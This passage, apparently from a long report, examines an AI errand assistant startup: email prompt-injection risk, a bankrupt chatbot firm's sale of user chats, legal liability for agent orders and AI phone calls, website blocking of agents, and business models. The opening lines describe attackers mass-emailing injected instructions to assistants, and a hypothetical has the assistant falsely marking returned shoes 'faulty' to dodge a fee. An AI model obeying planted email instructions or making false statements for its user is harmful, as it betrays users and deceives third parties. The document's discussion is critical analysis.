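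Models have become more resistant since then, but attackers can send email to millions of people almost for free. If one attempt in a thousand succeeded, a million emails would still compromise a thousand assistants. No public test appears to show how well Haven resists these attacks.

### When the company fails

A startup that protects its users' data well may still run out of money. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its most valuable assets included its app, its AI models and its users' chats.

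The first contract to sell the Character.AI platform, for $10 million, was with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract required a court order allowing chats to move to the buyer without further consent from anyone. Character.AI's statements in the contract about user consent and age checks lapsed once the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for after that. The buyer had existed for three days when it signed the contract. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it.

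Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some of the chats were about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and the data also included IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to flagged users. The states pointed out that the company's privacy policy had said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." They also objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), from Oregon's justice department.

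Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that it is selling to a data buyer and says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not move. Excluding them is a real concession to the states' main concern, though it may miss children who gave a false age when they signed up. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

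The price, which also covers the brand, the apps and the models, is about $1.70 per adult US account. The chats are still sensitive for the people who wrote them, however low the price.

Nothing suggests that Hello Haven is in financial trouble, but it is unclear whether "never sold" covers a sale of the whole company. Character.AI's users now face the same question. Under US law, a bankrupt company whose privacy policy bars it from transferring personal data can sell that data only in a way that fits the policy, or after a court has considered a privacy review and found that the sale would break no other law. A policy that expressly covers bankruptcy and changes of ownership would therefore protect Maya better than a slogan in an app store.

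She can also cut off the assistant's access to her mailbox at any time through her mail provider. That would stop a new owner from reading new messages, but Daniel's email would already be in the assistant's memory.

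## Who is responsible for what the assistant says and agrees to?

Disconnecting the mailbox wouldn't cancel bookings or orders the assistant had already made. Under US law, the user is usually responsible for them.

In law, an agent is a person or organisation that agrees to act for someone else, so software called an "agent" isn't one. If Maya hired a human secretary, the secretary would owe her loyalty and care, and Maya could sue over a breach of either. Maya could often refuse to honour a purchase the secretary had no permission to make, unless Maya had given the shop reason to think the secretary had permission. Software can't owe duties or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This can leave the user worse off, because it is harder to argue that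 a tool exceeded its authority than that an employee did.

The main rules for contracts made through software come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, set out in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two automated tools, which the Act calls "electronic agents", form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which includes acts done through an electronic agent, according to the official commentary.

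The federal E-SIGN Act leads to a similar result in New York. The 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't cover a spoken agreement that nobody stores, but ordinary contract law would probably bind Maya to a restaurant reservation that the assistant made by phone.

The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. They expected that later programs might learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition. A court could therefore decide that a wholly unexpected action by a language model was not its user's act, but users can't rely on that.

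### Ten pairs instead of one

After returning the blue shoes, Maya asks for one $84 pair in a larger size. The assistant enters 10 in the quantity box, and the shop charges her $840.

Section 10 of the Act, as enacted in West Virginia (West Virginia Legislature, *Effect of change or error*), lets an individual cancel an order that resulted from her own error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

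But Maya didn't make the error. Her own assistant did, and the official commentary limits this right to human mistakes. The outcome therefore depends on who turned one pair into ten:

| What went wrong | Can Maya cancel the extra nine pairs? |
|---|---|
| Maya typed 10 on the shop's site, which had no review page | Yes, if she meets the conditions in section 10 |
| Maya typed 10 and then approved a review page showing 10 | Only under the general law of mistake |
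| Her assistant entered 10 | Probably only under the general law of mistake |
| The shop's software changed her 1 to 10 | Probably, because she never offered to buy ten |

Section 10 has a separate rule for parties who agreed on a procedure to catch errors. If the shop had promised to confirm large orders by text and then skipped the text, Maya could cancel, as long as her side had followed the procedure and the text would have exposed the mistake. Few small shops have such an agreement with their customers' assistants.

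That leaves the general law of mistake, which is harder to satisfy. Maya would have to show that the error mattered a great deal to the bargain and that she didn't bear the risk of it. She would also have to show either that the shop had reason to know of the error or that enforcing the order would be unconscionable. Ten identical pairs of running shoes in one size is an odd order for a household, so she has a reasonable case. Her case would be much weaker if the assistant had ordered ten packs of batteries. The shop would reply that she chose to use the assistant and should bear the risk of its mistakes.

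Her bank may not help either. Federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but Maya gave the assistant her card to buy shoes, so the purchase may not count as unauthorised. Her most likely remedy is the shop's returns policy, which would mean paying some fees and going to the post office.

She could ask the assistant's maker to cover those costs. Courts usually leave purely financial losses from a faulty product to the contract between the parties, and software companies' terms often cap what they owe at the amount the user has paid, which could be nothing for a free app. The confirmation message is better protection than any of these rules, provided it includes the quantity.

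### False statements

The assistant could also bind Maya to a false statement, which she is less likely to notice than an order. Suppose it ticks "faulty" on the returns form to avoid the $6 fee. Fraud generally requires knowledge or recklessness, so Maya probably hasn't committed it if she had no idea. But a false statement, even an innocent one, can let the other side undo a deal if the statement was important enough, and the shop could reasonably ask for its $6.

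Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

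Air Canada put the chatbot on its own site to inform its own customers. When a personal assistant makes a false statement to a shop, the user chose the assistant, but another company built and runs it. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't settle how the user and that company should share the blame, and its decisions don't bind American courts.

### A call to a restaurant and a call to a friend

Maya asks the assistant to move the birthday dinner from Friday to Saturday. It phones the restaurant's landline, then phones her friend Priya's mobile to tell her the new date, using a synthetic voice both times.

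The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". This restriction applies even to a single call, although Congress was mainly concerned with mass robocalls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. It found that the Act allows no exemption for systems that converse like a live person.

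The restaurant is the easier case. The consent rules cover mobile phones, home lines and a few special categories such as emergency lines, but not ordinary business landlines, so the assistant can call those without permission. However, many small restaurants take bookings on a mobile, and the number alone may not show which it is. FCC rules also require an artificial-voice message to identify, at the start, whoever is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number.

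To call Priya's mobile, the caller needs her prior express consent unless it is an emergency. The FCC has long held that people who give out their number agree to calls related to the reason they gave it. Priya gave Maya her number to make plans, which supports a call about dinner. But she gave it to a friend, and may never have imagined a machine using it. If Priya had a home landline instead, an FCC exemption would allow up to three non-commercial calls in 30 days without her consent. The artificial-voice rule would not apply to a text message.

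Priya could sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful or knowing. Few people would sue a friend over a dinner invitation, but the company behind the assistant faces a greater risk, because 10,000 unlawful calls at $500 each would cost it $5 million.

Whether Maya or the company made the call depends on who controlled it. In 2015 the FCC compared two apps that sent invitations by text. TextMe users chose the recipients and decided whether to send, so they were the senders. Glide sent invitations to a user's whole contact list and gave the user little control, so the company was the sender. By that reasoning, Maya is probably the caller when she asks the assistant to ring Priya. If the assistant decides on its own to ring all twelve guests, the company looks more like the caller.

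The Supreme Court has since weakened the FCC's authority over all these questions. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about unwanted faxes, it held 6–3 that district courts hearing such lawsuits aren't bound by the agency's reading of the Act. They must interpret the law themselves, giving the agency's view appropriate respect. A judge could therefore decide that a two-way conversation with an AI isn't the kind of call Congress meant, though that seems unlikely because "artificial voice" naturally describes synthetic speech. A judge could also reject the FCC's generous view of consent, which is Maya's best defence for the call to Priya.

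In August 2024 the FCC proposed to define AI-generated calls and to require callers to disclose the use of AI, both when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. It also proposed to protect people with disabilities who use AI to speak on the phone. The agency does not appear to have adopted final rules on these points.

### Recording the call and disclosing the AI

Federal law lets one party to a call record it without telling the other. About a dozen states, including California, Florida and Washington, generally require everyone's consent. California's main recording law covers only confidential conversations, and a table booking probably isn't one. A separate California provision for mobile and cordless phones also covers calls that aren't confidential, so the call to Priya carries more risk. People recorded illegally in California can claim $5,000 per violation, and the state's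 courts have applied its law to callers from elsewhere.

It is less clear whether an assistant that keeps only a transcript or summary is recording the call. The software companies that process the sound may also count as eavesdroppers. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies' customer-service lines sued Google for using AI to listen to the calls. A federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. Contract terms that stop a model provider from using call audio could therefore help both the assistant's maker and the people on the call.

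State laws on disclosing AI mostly protect consumers from businesses. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose that when a consumer clearly asks. California's bot law covers online conversations meant to deceive someone into a purchase or a vote. Neither law fits well when a consumer's assistant phones a restaurant. Another California law, in force since 2025, requires callers who use automatic dialling equipment to disclose AI-generated voices in prerecorded messages, but a conversation the model generates as it goes may not count as prerecorded.

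The assistant can satisfy most of these rules by opening each call with "I'm an AI assistant calling for Maya, and I'm recording this call." Some clerks will hang up when they hear this, which would lower the assistant's success rate, so a company has a commercial reason to leave the sentence out.

### Can a website refuse the assistant?

If the shop's website blocks AI agents, Maya may have to return the shoes herself. The main American test of whether a website's owner can bar these agents is Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant.

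Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) told Perplexity to identify its agents and stop disguising Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon also raised concerns about the security of customers' data and the loss of its personalised shopping pages.

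Perplexity called this bullying. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argued that Amazon cared more about showing people adverts and sponsored results than about making shopping easier. It also pointed out that Comet kept users' Amazon passwords on their own devices. On appeal, Perplexity compared using the assistant to opening a browser and visiting the site, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

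Amazon won a temporary injunction in March 2026. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported that Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but "without authorization by Amazon". She barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store, but the ban was soon on hold pending an appeal.

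On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban. Its central reason, quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, was that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that reading.

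Comet's technical design mattered a great deal to the ruling. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Comet takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court left open whether a company would be liable if its servers did, or if its agent had more autonomy. An assistant that works by text message may not run through the user's computer at all, and browser agents often run on remote machines. The ruling would give companies less protection for agents that work this way. Hello Haven hasn't published where its browser agent runs.

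The court also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, sees a trade-off. If every site can make its own rules against agents legally binding, people could break a contract by running an everyday errand. But Amazon had made its wishes clear, and website owners need some power to keep out hostile software.

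On 10 September, the appeals court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law rather than hacking law. If Perplexity misdescribed how Comet reaches Amazon, that would undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling. There appears to be no decision on the new complaint yet.

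Amazon has shown that it can block an assistant without going to court. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon told users in a pop-up that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. It complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, though Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity's comparison with a browser better fits Maya, who is returning her own shoes from her own account. But the August ruling doesn't require shops to serve her assistant, so a company that advertises returns and orders depends on the cooperation of many shops.

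### Should the company have to be loyal?

A human secretary who booked Maya the more expensive of two flights to earn a secret commission would break a legal duty to her. The maker of an AI assistant doesn't automatically owe her the same duty, though she may trust the software with more of her life than she would a secretary.

Some legal scholars want to change that. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, who owe special duties because clients have to tell them private facts and can't easily check their work. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. Under such a duty, the company that makes an assistant couldn't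 have it pick Maya's flight based on a hidden payment, or use her burnout to sell her a subscription.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objections in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, which can conflict with users' interests when the company profits from users' attention and data. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would make such businesses look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant firms. Their main target was Facebook, and the objection has less force against a small company whose users pay it directly, so whether a company can keep such a duty depends heavily on how it earns its money.

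A user's interests are also hard to define. If Maya asks for a 6 a.m. flight and her history shows she always regrets them, a loyal assistant might book it, warn her or suggest a later one. Loyalty to her also needs a limit, or it would justify the false "faulty" tick. Human agents have the same limit, since their duty doesn't require them to break the law for a client. A duty of loyalty also wouldn't cover the ten pairs of shoes, which resulted from carelessness. For that, Maya would need a duty of care that the company couldn't disclaim in its terms.

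The Data Care Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but Congress didn't pass it. Existing law is narrower. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices, so a company must keep its promises, including "never sold", and have evidence for its claims about its product's abilities. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the act against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

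Secretly favouring a shop that pays commission could also count as deception if the company led users to expect neutral advice. But only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on deception, so users who want to sue must rely on state consumer laws or their contract. An assistant company could give users more grounds to sue by writing a duty of loyalty into its terms, which would make disloyalty a breach of contract.

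## Why did Mayfield invest, and how could the company earn money against larger rivals?

A company can more easily keep a promise of loyalty to its users if they are its only source of income. For ten years Frank Addante led Rubicon Project, which sold advertising space for websites and charged both the buyers and the sellers. In 2017 the Guardian newspaper accused it of taking secret commissions.

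### The founders' records

Addante's first internet company was Starting Point, a search engine. It was the seventh most popular website in 1997, according to a company biography on the investor site of Telaria, an advertising company that later merged with Rubicon Project. CMGI, an internet investment company, later bought Starting Point. From 1998 to 2000 Addante was chief technology officer of L90, an internet advertising company, where he developed an early system for delivering adverts to web pages. L90 went public, and DoubleClick, another advertising company, acquired it. In 2002 he founded StrongMail, which provided email infrastructure to businesses.

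Rubicon Project's *Form 10-K/A*, filed in 2018, lists him as chief executive from April 2007 to March 2017. The company grew fast for most of that time. Revenue rose 54% in 2012, to $57.1 million, and the company listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2014. When it filed to go public, the analyst Denne noted in *No turning back from IPO for Rubicon* that its exchange captured a larger share of advertising spending than any of its recently listed peers did.

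Those high fees became a weakness when publishers adopted header bidding, in which a web page requests bids from several exchanges at once. Rubicon lost business to cheaper rivals. Its shares fell from a high of $20.37 in the second quarter of 2016 to a low of $5.39 in the first quarter of 2017, when Addante stepped down as chief executive. In its *10-K* for 2017, Rubicon Project admitted to a "lack of a clear path to growth and profitability".

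Less is on record about Duc Chau, who worked at Myspace, an early social network, helped start Rubicon Project, and later worked at Yieldmo, another advertising-technology company. Most of the two founders' experience is in selling technology to businesses. Their consumer products, Starting Point and Myspace, peaked before most people owned a smartphone.

### An auction for every advert

When a reader opens a news site, the page has empty spaces for adverts. Rubicon's exchange described each space and its likely audience to possible buyers, collected their bids, chose a winner and had the advert delivered before the page finished loading. Rubicon Project's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014) reported about 300 automated decisions per transaction and 25 billion transactions a week.

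Some of this experience is useful for building an assistant. Rubicon had technical links to more than 500 sellers of advertising, and an assistant needs reliable links to mail providers, calendars and shops. The exchange also had to choose quickly and cheaply among many options, as an orchestration layer does when it chooses a model for each step. But a misplaced advert costs a fraction of a penny and nobody has to phone a clerk to fix it, while a single mistake by the assistant could cost Maya $84. Rubicon could also learn from billions of similar sales, whereas Maya's errands are few and varied.

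### The Guardian's complaint

The Guardian sued Rubicon in the High Court in London in March 2017. Its contract let Rubicon keep 10% of the revenue from the newspaper's advertising space, according to Digiday's *What to know about The Guardian-Rubicon Project lawsuit*. The Guardian alleged that between 2010 and 2016 Rubicon had also charged the buyers fees, which it kept and left out of its monthly reports. The disputed sum was about £1.2 million.

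For example, suppose an advertiser pays £1.00, the exchange keeps 10p as a buyer fee, and the remaining 90p goes into the auction. The exchange then takes its agreed 10% of the 90p, which is 9p. The newspaper receives 81p and sees a fee of 10%, though the exchange has kept 19p of the advertiser's pound.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Guardian argued that Rubicon was its agent and so had to act in good faith, avoid conflicts of interest and make no profit from its position without the Guardian's knowledge and consent. A human secretary would owe Maya much the same duties.

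Rubicon replied that it had disclosed its buyer fees in public filings and in a contract the Guardian had signed more than a year earlier, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *The Guardian is suing Rubicon Project for undisclosed buyer fees*. It denied that the fees were secret commissions. It countersued, claiming the Guardian had broken the contract by letting other companies sell some of its space.

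The 2014 registration statement partly supports Rubicon because it disclosed that the company billed buyers for the advertising "plus fees, if any". A careful reader could have learned that buyer fees might exist, but not how much Rubicon was keeping from the Guardian's sales. The contract would also do little to justify fees going back to 2010 unless it was several years old. However, AdExchanger's *More On The Widespread Fee Practice Behind The Guardian’s Lawsuit* reported that most platforms of this kind charged buyers as well, and that many publishers didn't realise it.

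Rubicon and the Guardian settled in October 2018 (Rubicon Project, 2018). Rubicon agreed to pay a confidential sum that was "immaterial to the company from a financial standpoint", according to a court filing quoted in AdExchanger's *Guardian Settles Suit Vs Rubicon; In-Housing Road Bumps At Vodafone?*. No court decided whether the exchange owed the newspaper an agent's duties. Addante was chief executive throughout the disputed period, but the Guardian sued only the company.

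By then Rubicon had a new chief executive, Michael Barrett, who had dropped the buyer fees in November 2017 (announced in AdExchanger's *Rubicon Project Eliminates Buy-Side Fees*). In 2018 advertisers spent 18% more through the exchange, but Rubicon reported that its revenue fell 20%, mainly because the fees had gone. The share of spending it kept fell from 18.5% to 12.6%. Barrett also said that buyer fees had subsidised publishers' fees (AdExchanger's *Rubicon Grows Revenue But Bid Shading Is Driving Down Publisher CPMs*), so the Guardian might have paid more than 10% without them.

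An assistant company that charged Maya a subscription and also took commissions from shops would have the same conflict of interest. Rubicon's experience suggests that such a company should decide early whether to take commissions, because giving them up later can cost a fifth of its revenue.

### Mayfield's reasons

In November 2025, Mayfield and Boldstart Ventures led a $10.3 million round for Uare.ai, which makes AI replicas of individuals. In *Uare.ai Raises $10.3M to Build the Future of Individual Artificial Intelligence*, Mayfield's managing partner, Navin Chaddha, explained the firm's interest in personal AI by describing a shift "away from one-size-fits-all models toward deeply personal intelligence" and saying that "we invest in people first and foremost". He was talking about Uare.ai, but both reasons fit Hello Haven.

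Uare.ai's chief executive, Robert LoCascio, founded the customer-service software company LivePerson and took it public, as Addante did with Rubicon. Investors in very young companies have little to judge besides the founder's history. "At some point, you're betting on the jockey as much as the horse," the investor Samyr Laine told Carta. Addante's record may help explain how Hello Haven could announce a $15 million round in September when its app had four App Store ratings in May.

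The two products also overlap. LoCascio calls his a "second brain", the phrase Hello Haven used for Haven in May. They are not yet close competitors, because Uare.ai is mainly for creators and professionals who want to earn money from their knowledge, while Haven is for chores. By backing both, Mayfield improves its chances of owning part of a successful personal AI company without having to predict which version people will want.

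A venture firm can also justify an investment that will probably fail. Suppose Mayfield invested when Hello Haven was valued at $60 million, and later funding rounds halve Mayfield's percentage stake. If Hello Haven then reached $1.25 billion, the valuation Wabi announced in October, the stake would be worth about ten times what Mayfield paid. A one-in-ten chance of that outcome would be enough for Mayfield to break even on average, before accounting for the years of waiting.

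### Large for a pre-seed round, ordinary for a seed round

Carta found that only 8% of pre-seed rounds in the last quarter of 2025 were above $5 million, while 35% were below $250,000. In its review of 2025, Carta reported a median valuation cap of around $10 million for rounds between $250,000 and $1 million.

AI companies and well-known investors both push up the size of early funding rounds. AI startups took 49% of all pre-seed money in the first half of 2026, according to Carta. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, which follows deals by leading venture firms, found that their median pre-seed or seed deal was 3.3 times the median for the whole market.

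Companies also choose what to call their funding rounds. Eigen, a startup whose AI introduces people to each other, raised $15 million in April and called it a seed round, according to Pulse 2.0's *Eigen 15 Million Seed Funding Raised To Build Mutual Friend AI Platform* (2026). F13, which makes an AI model for charts and diagrams, announced a pre-seed round six days after Hello Haven's. Stanciuc (2026) reported the amount as $5 million in *F13 raises $5M pre-seed to build an AI model*. Ollie, a household assistant, raised its seed round the same month.

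| Company | Amount | Label | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Haven | $15 million | Pre-seed | Mayfield |
| Eigen | $15 million | Seed | Benchmark |
| Uare.ai | $10.3 million | Seed | Mayfield, Boldstart Ventures |
| Ollie | $7.5 million | Seed | Khosla Ventures |
| F13 | $5 million | Pre-seed | Credo Ventures, Point Nine Capital |

A $15 million seed round from a prominent firm would be large but not strange. But whatever the company calls the round, investors in the next one will compare Hello Haven's progress with the money it has already raised.

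### Is the user's memory worth more than the model?

The case for an independent assistant is that AI models are becoming interchangeable, while an assistant's knowledge of its user and its permission to act are not. Hello Haven can switch to a better model without Maya losing her memory graph, connected accounts or standing instructions, but she would have to set them all up again if she switched assistants. On this view, competition between model makers helps Hello Haven by lowering the price it pays for models.

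Most of the memory, however, comes from Maya's mailbox, which a rival can read as soon as she signs in. The rival would find her dentist, her shoe size and her usual airline in the same emails. It wouldn't find the spending limit she gave Haven, her corrections of Haven's mistakes or what happened on Haven's phone calls. Those details are valuable, but many of them would fit on a page or two.

Extra detail about a user can also be less useful than it seems. Park and colleagues removed most of each interview, and their model still predicted people's survey answers almost as well. Errands depend more on exact facts, but a rival may still need only weeks with a user to learn most of what matters.

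Moving memory between AI services is also getting easier, with import tools like Google's for Gemini. Such tools help a newcomer, because someone with two years of ChatGPT history can try Haven without starting from nothing, but they also make it easier to leave. For memory to keep users from switching, it has to be easy to import and hard to export, which would conflict with Hello Haven's promise that "Your data is yours."

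Hornstein reports that First Person Labs, a startup that was seven months old when it launched, wants to make AI models more personal than ChatGPT's memory of its users already makes them. If it or Engram succeeds in building a user's history into the model itself, models will no longer be interchangeable, and an assistant that keeps its memory outside the model could be at a disadvantage.

### Startups with the same idea

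Wabi, which calls itself a personal assistant "built for life together", has far more money than Hello Haven. It raised $55 million in October, which it attributes to strong interest after its public launch. Investors received only about 4% of the company, so Wabi could raise a lot more before its founders lost control. Hello Haven probably gave up a much larger share for about a quarter of the cash.

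Ollie is closer to Haven in how it works. *San Diego AI startup Ollie secures $7.5 million in seed funding* (Ramesh, 2026) describes an assistant that people text, and that can order groceries, set appointments, pay bills and join a family's group chat. When it needs to use a website, it opens a browser on a remote computer and users log in there, so they don't have to give Ollie their passwords. Ollie charges a subscription and doesn't sell customers' information or train language models on it. The company says it uses models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

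Texting and a privacy promise therefore won't set Haven apart. Phone calls might, since Ramesh doesn't list them among Ollie's abilities. But any startup can buy a voice model for a few cents a minute, so Haven would have to handle calls better than its rivals, not just offer them first.

### The companies that own the phone and the mailbox

Apple, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon all have assistants of their own, and each starts with something that Hello Haven lacks.

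| Company | Control over phones | Information it starts with | What can pay for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Makes the iPhone and its operating system | Calendar, contacts and messages on the device | Sales of devices and services |
| Google | Makes Android | Gmail, Calendar, Maps and searches | Advertising and subscriptions |
| OpenAI | Runs as an app | Past ChatGPT conversations | Subscriptions and sales to businesses |
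| Meta | Runs as an app, but owns WhatsApp and Instagram | Social connections and activity | Advertising |
| Amazon | Runs as an app, and on its own speakers | Shopping history | Shopping and Prime memberships |
| Hello Haven | Runs as an app, and by phone, text and email | Whatever each user connects | Investors' money, so far |

Apple's advantage is the hardest to copy, because it can let its own assistant read an iPhone owner's text messages with friends. Other companies' apps can't read them, so if Priya texts Maya to change the dinner, Haven won't know unless Maya forwards the message. Google competes with outside assistants, which need its approval to read Gmail. It also sells AI models to some of these competitors, such as Ollie.

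Large companies can afford to give an assistant away if it sells phones, adverts or memberships. Rubicon had this problem with Google, which owned an exchange as well as the software publishers used to manage their adverts and a lot of data. In a November 2017 internal email published by the Department of Justice, the Google executive Eisar Lipkovitz doubted that Rubicon could run a real business on fees of 5% or even 10%. Google staff also discussed how owning all three gave the company "cover" for charging more than other exchanges. Rubicon did survive as an independent company, with fees of 12.6% in 2018.

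Independence could still help Haven. Google and Amazon have reason to make their assistants favor their own services and stores, so a user who shops everywhere may prefer an assistant from a company with nothing else to sell. Rivalry between large companies also limits what their assistants can do, as when Amazon blocked Meta's Muse. But Amazon could block Haven just as easily, and Hello Haven has much less bargaining power than Meta.

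Hello Haven's best opportunities are probably the chores that large companies avoid because they are awkward or risky, such as arguing with a shop over a missing label. A large company might not want its assistant to phone millions of small businesses, some of which would complain. Hello Haven would keep this advantage only until a large rival decided that the calls were worth the trouble.

### How long would $15 million last?

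Hello Haven hasn't published its costs, so any budget is guesswork. If it had 50,000 active users who each cost $10 a month in models, phone lines and computing, it would spend $6 million a year on them. Twenty staff at $250,000 each would add $5 million a year. At $11 million a year, and with no revenue, the $15 million would last about 16 months.

The result depends heavily on how many users there are and how much they do:

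| Users | Monthly cost per user | Total yearly cost, with staff | $15 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 | $6.2 million | 29 months |
| 50,000 | $3 | $6.8 million | 26 months |
| 50,000 | $10 | $11 million | 16 months |
| 50,000 | $25 | $20 million | 9 months |
| 200,000 | $10 | $29 million | 6 months |

While the product is free, each new user makes the company's money run out sooner. Phone calls add to the expense. At 8 cents a minute, eight 15-minute calls cost $9.60, nearly the whole monthly allowance for one user. Models will probably get cheaper, but the cost per user may not fall, because people may give the product more errands. The budget also leaves out marketing, lawyers and offices, and the company may have spent some of the money before the announcement.

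### Who would pay?

Haven is free during its beta, and Hello Haven doesn't appear to have said how it will make money in the long run. The usual options are subscriptions, commissions and advertising. Each would have to cover the assumed $10 a month, and each would give the company different reasons to treat its users well or badly.

| Source of money | What would cover $10 a month for one user | What the company would gain from |
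|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Half of a $20 monthly fee | Users who stay, especially those who ask for little |
| Commission | $200 of orders, at 5% | More orders from the shops that pay, and fewer returns |
| Advertising | 1,000 advert views, at $10 per thousand | More time in the app and closer targeting |

A subscription fits Hello Haven's promises best, because the company would lose money if it annoyed the people who pay. But a user who pays $20 and asks for two reminders is more profitable than one who pays the same and asks for ten phone calls, so the company would still be tempted to ration calls or use cheaper, less reliable models for errands.

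Covering costs would also be hard. If every user paid $20 a month and cost $10, Hello Haven would need about 41,700 users to cover $5 million in annual salaries. If only 2% paid, as at the ADHD app Addie, and every user still cost $10, each payer would have to cover 50 people, or $500 a month. The real figure would be lower, because many registered users are inactive and cost almost nothing. Still, an assistant with expensive features can't rely on a small paying minority as cheaply run apps can. A short free trial would be much safer than a permanent free version.

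Commissions would be easy to start, since many shops already pay for referrals, but shops usually cancel the commission when a customer returns the goods. On Maya's $84 shoes, a 5% commission would be $4.20. If she returned them, the company would lose that and might spend another $1.20 on a phone call to the shop. The company would therefore earn most if its assistant ordered eagerly and handled returns slowly, the opposite of what Maya wants. Disclosing the commission would be more honest than what the Guardian accused Rubicon of, but it wouldn't remove that incentive.

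Both founders know advertising better than any other business, but it is the least suitable one for this product. At $10 per thousand views, Haven would have to show each user about 33 adverts a day to cover its costs, which is far too many for an assistant that is supposed to save time. It could charge much more for adverts aimed at people who are about to buy something, but it would have to use what it had read in their email to target them. That would be hard to explain for a company that tells its users "I don't share it", even if no advertiser ever saw the emails.

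Mayfield could also get its money back by selling its stake if a larger company bought Haven. Buyers acquired Addante's first two companies, and a larger rival might want Haven's engineers or its phone-call technology more than its customers. Investors could do well from such a sale even if Haven never earned lasting revenue, but the buyer might be the company that users had chosen Haven to avoid, and it could then hold their memories.

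Hello Haven has to choose soon because, on the 16-month budget, its money would run out in January 2028. Startups usually begin raising their next round at least six months before they run out of money, so by mid-2027 investors would want to see how many users stay and how many of them will pay.
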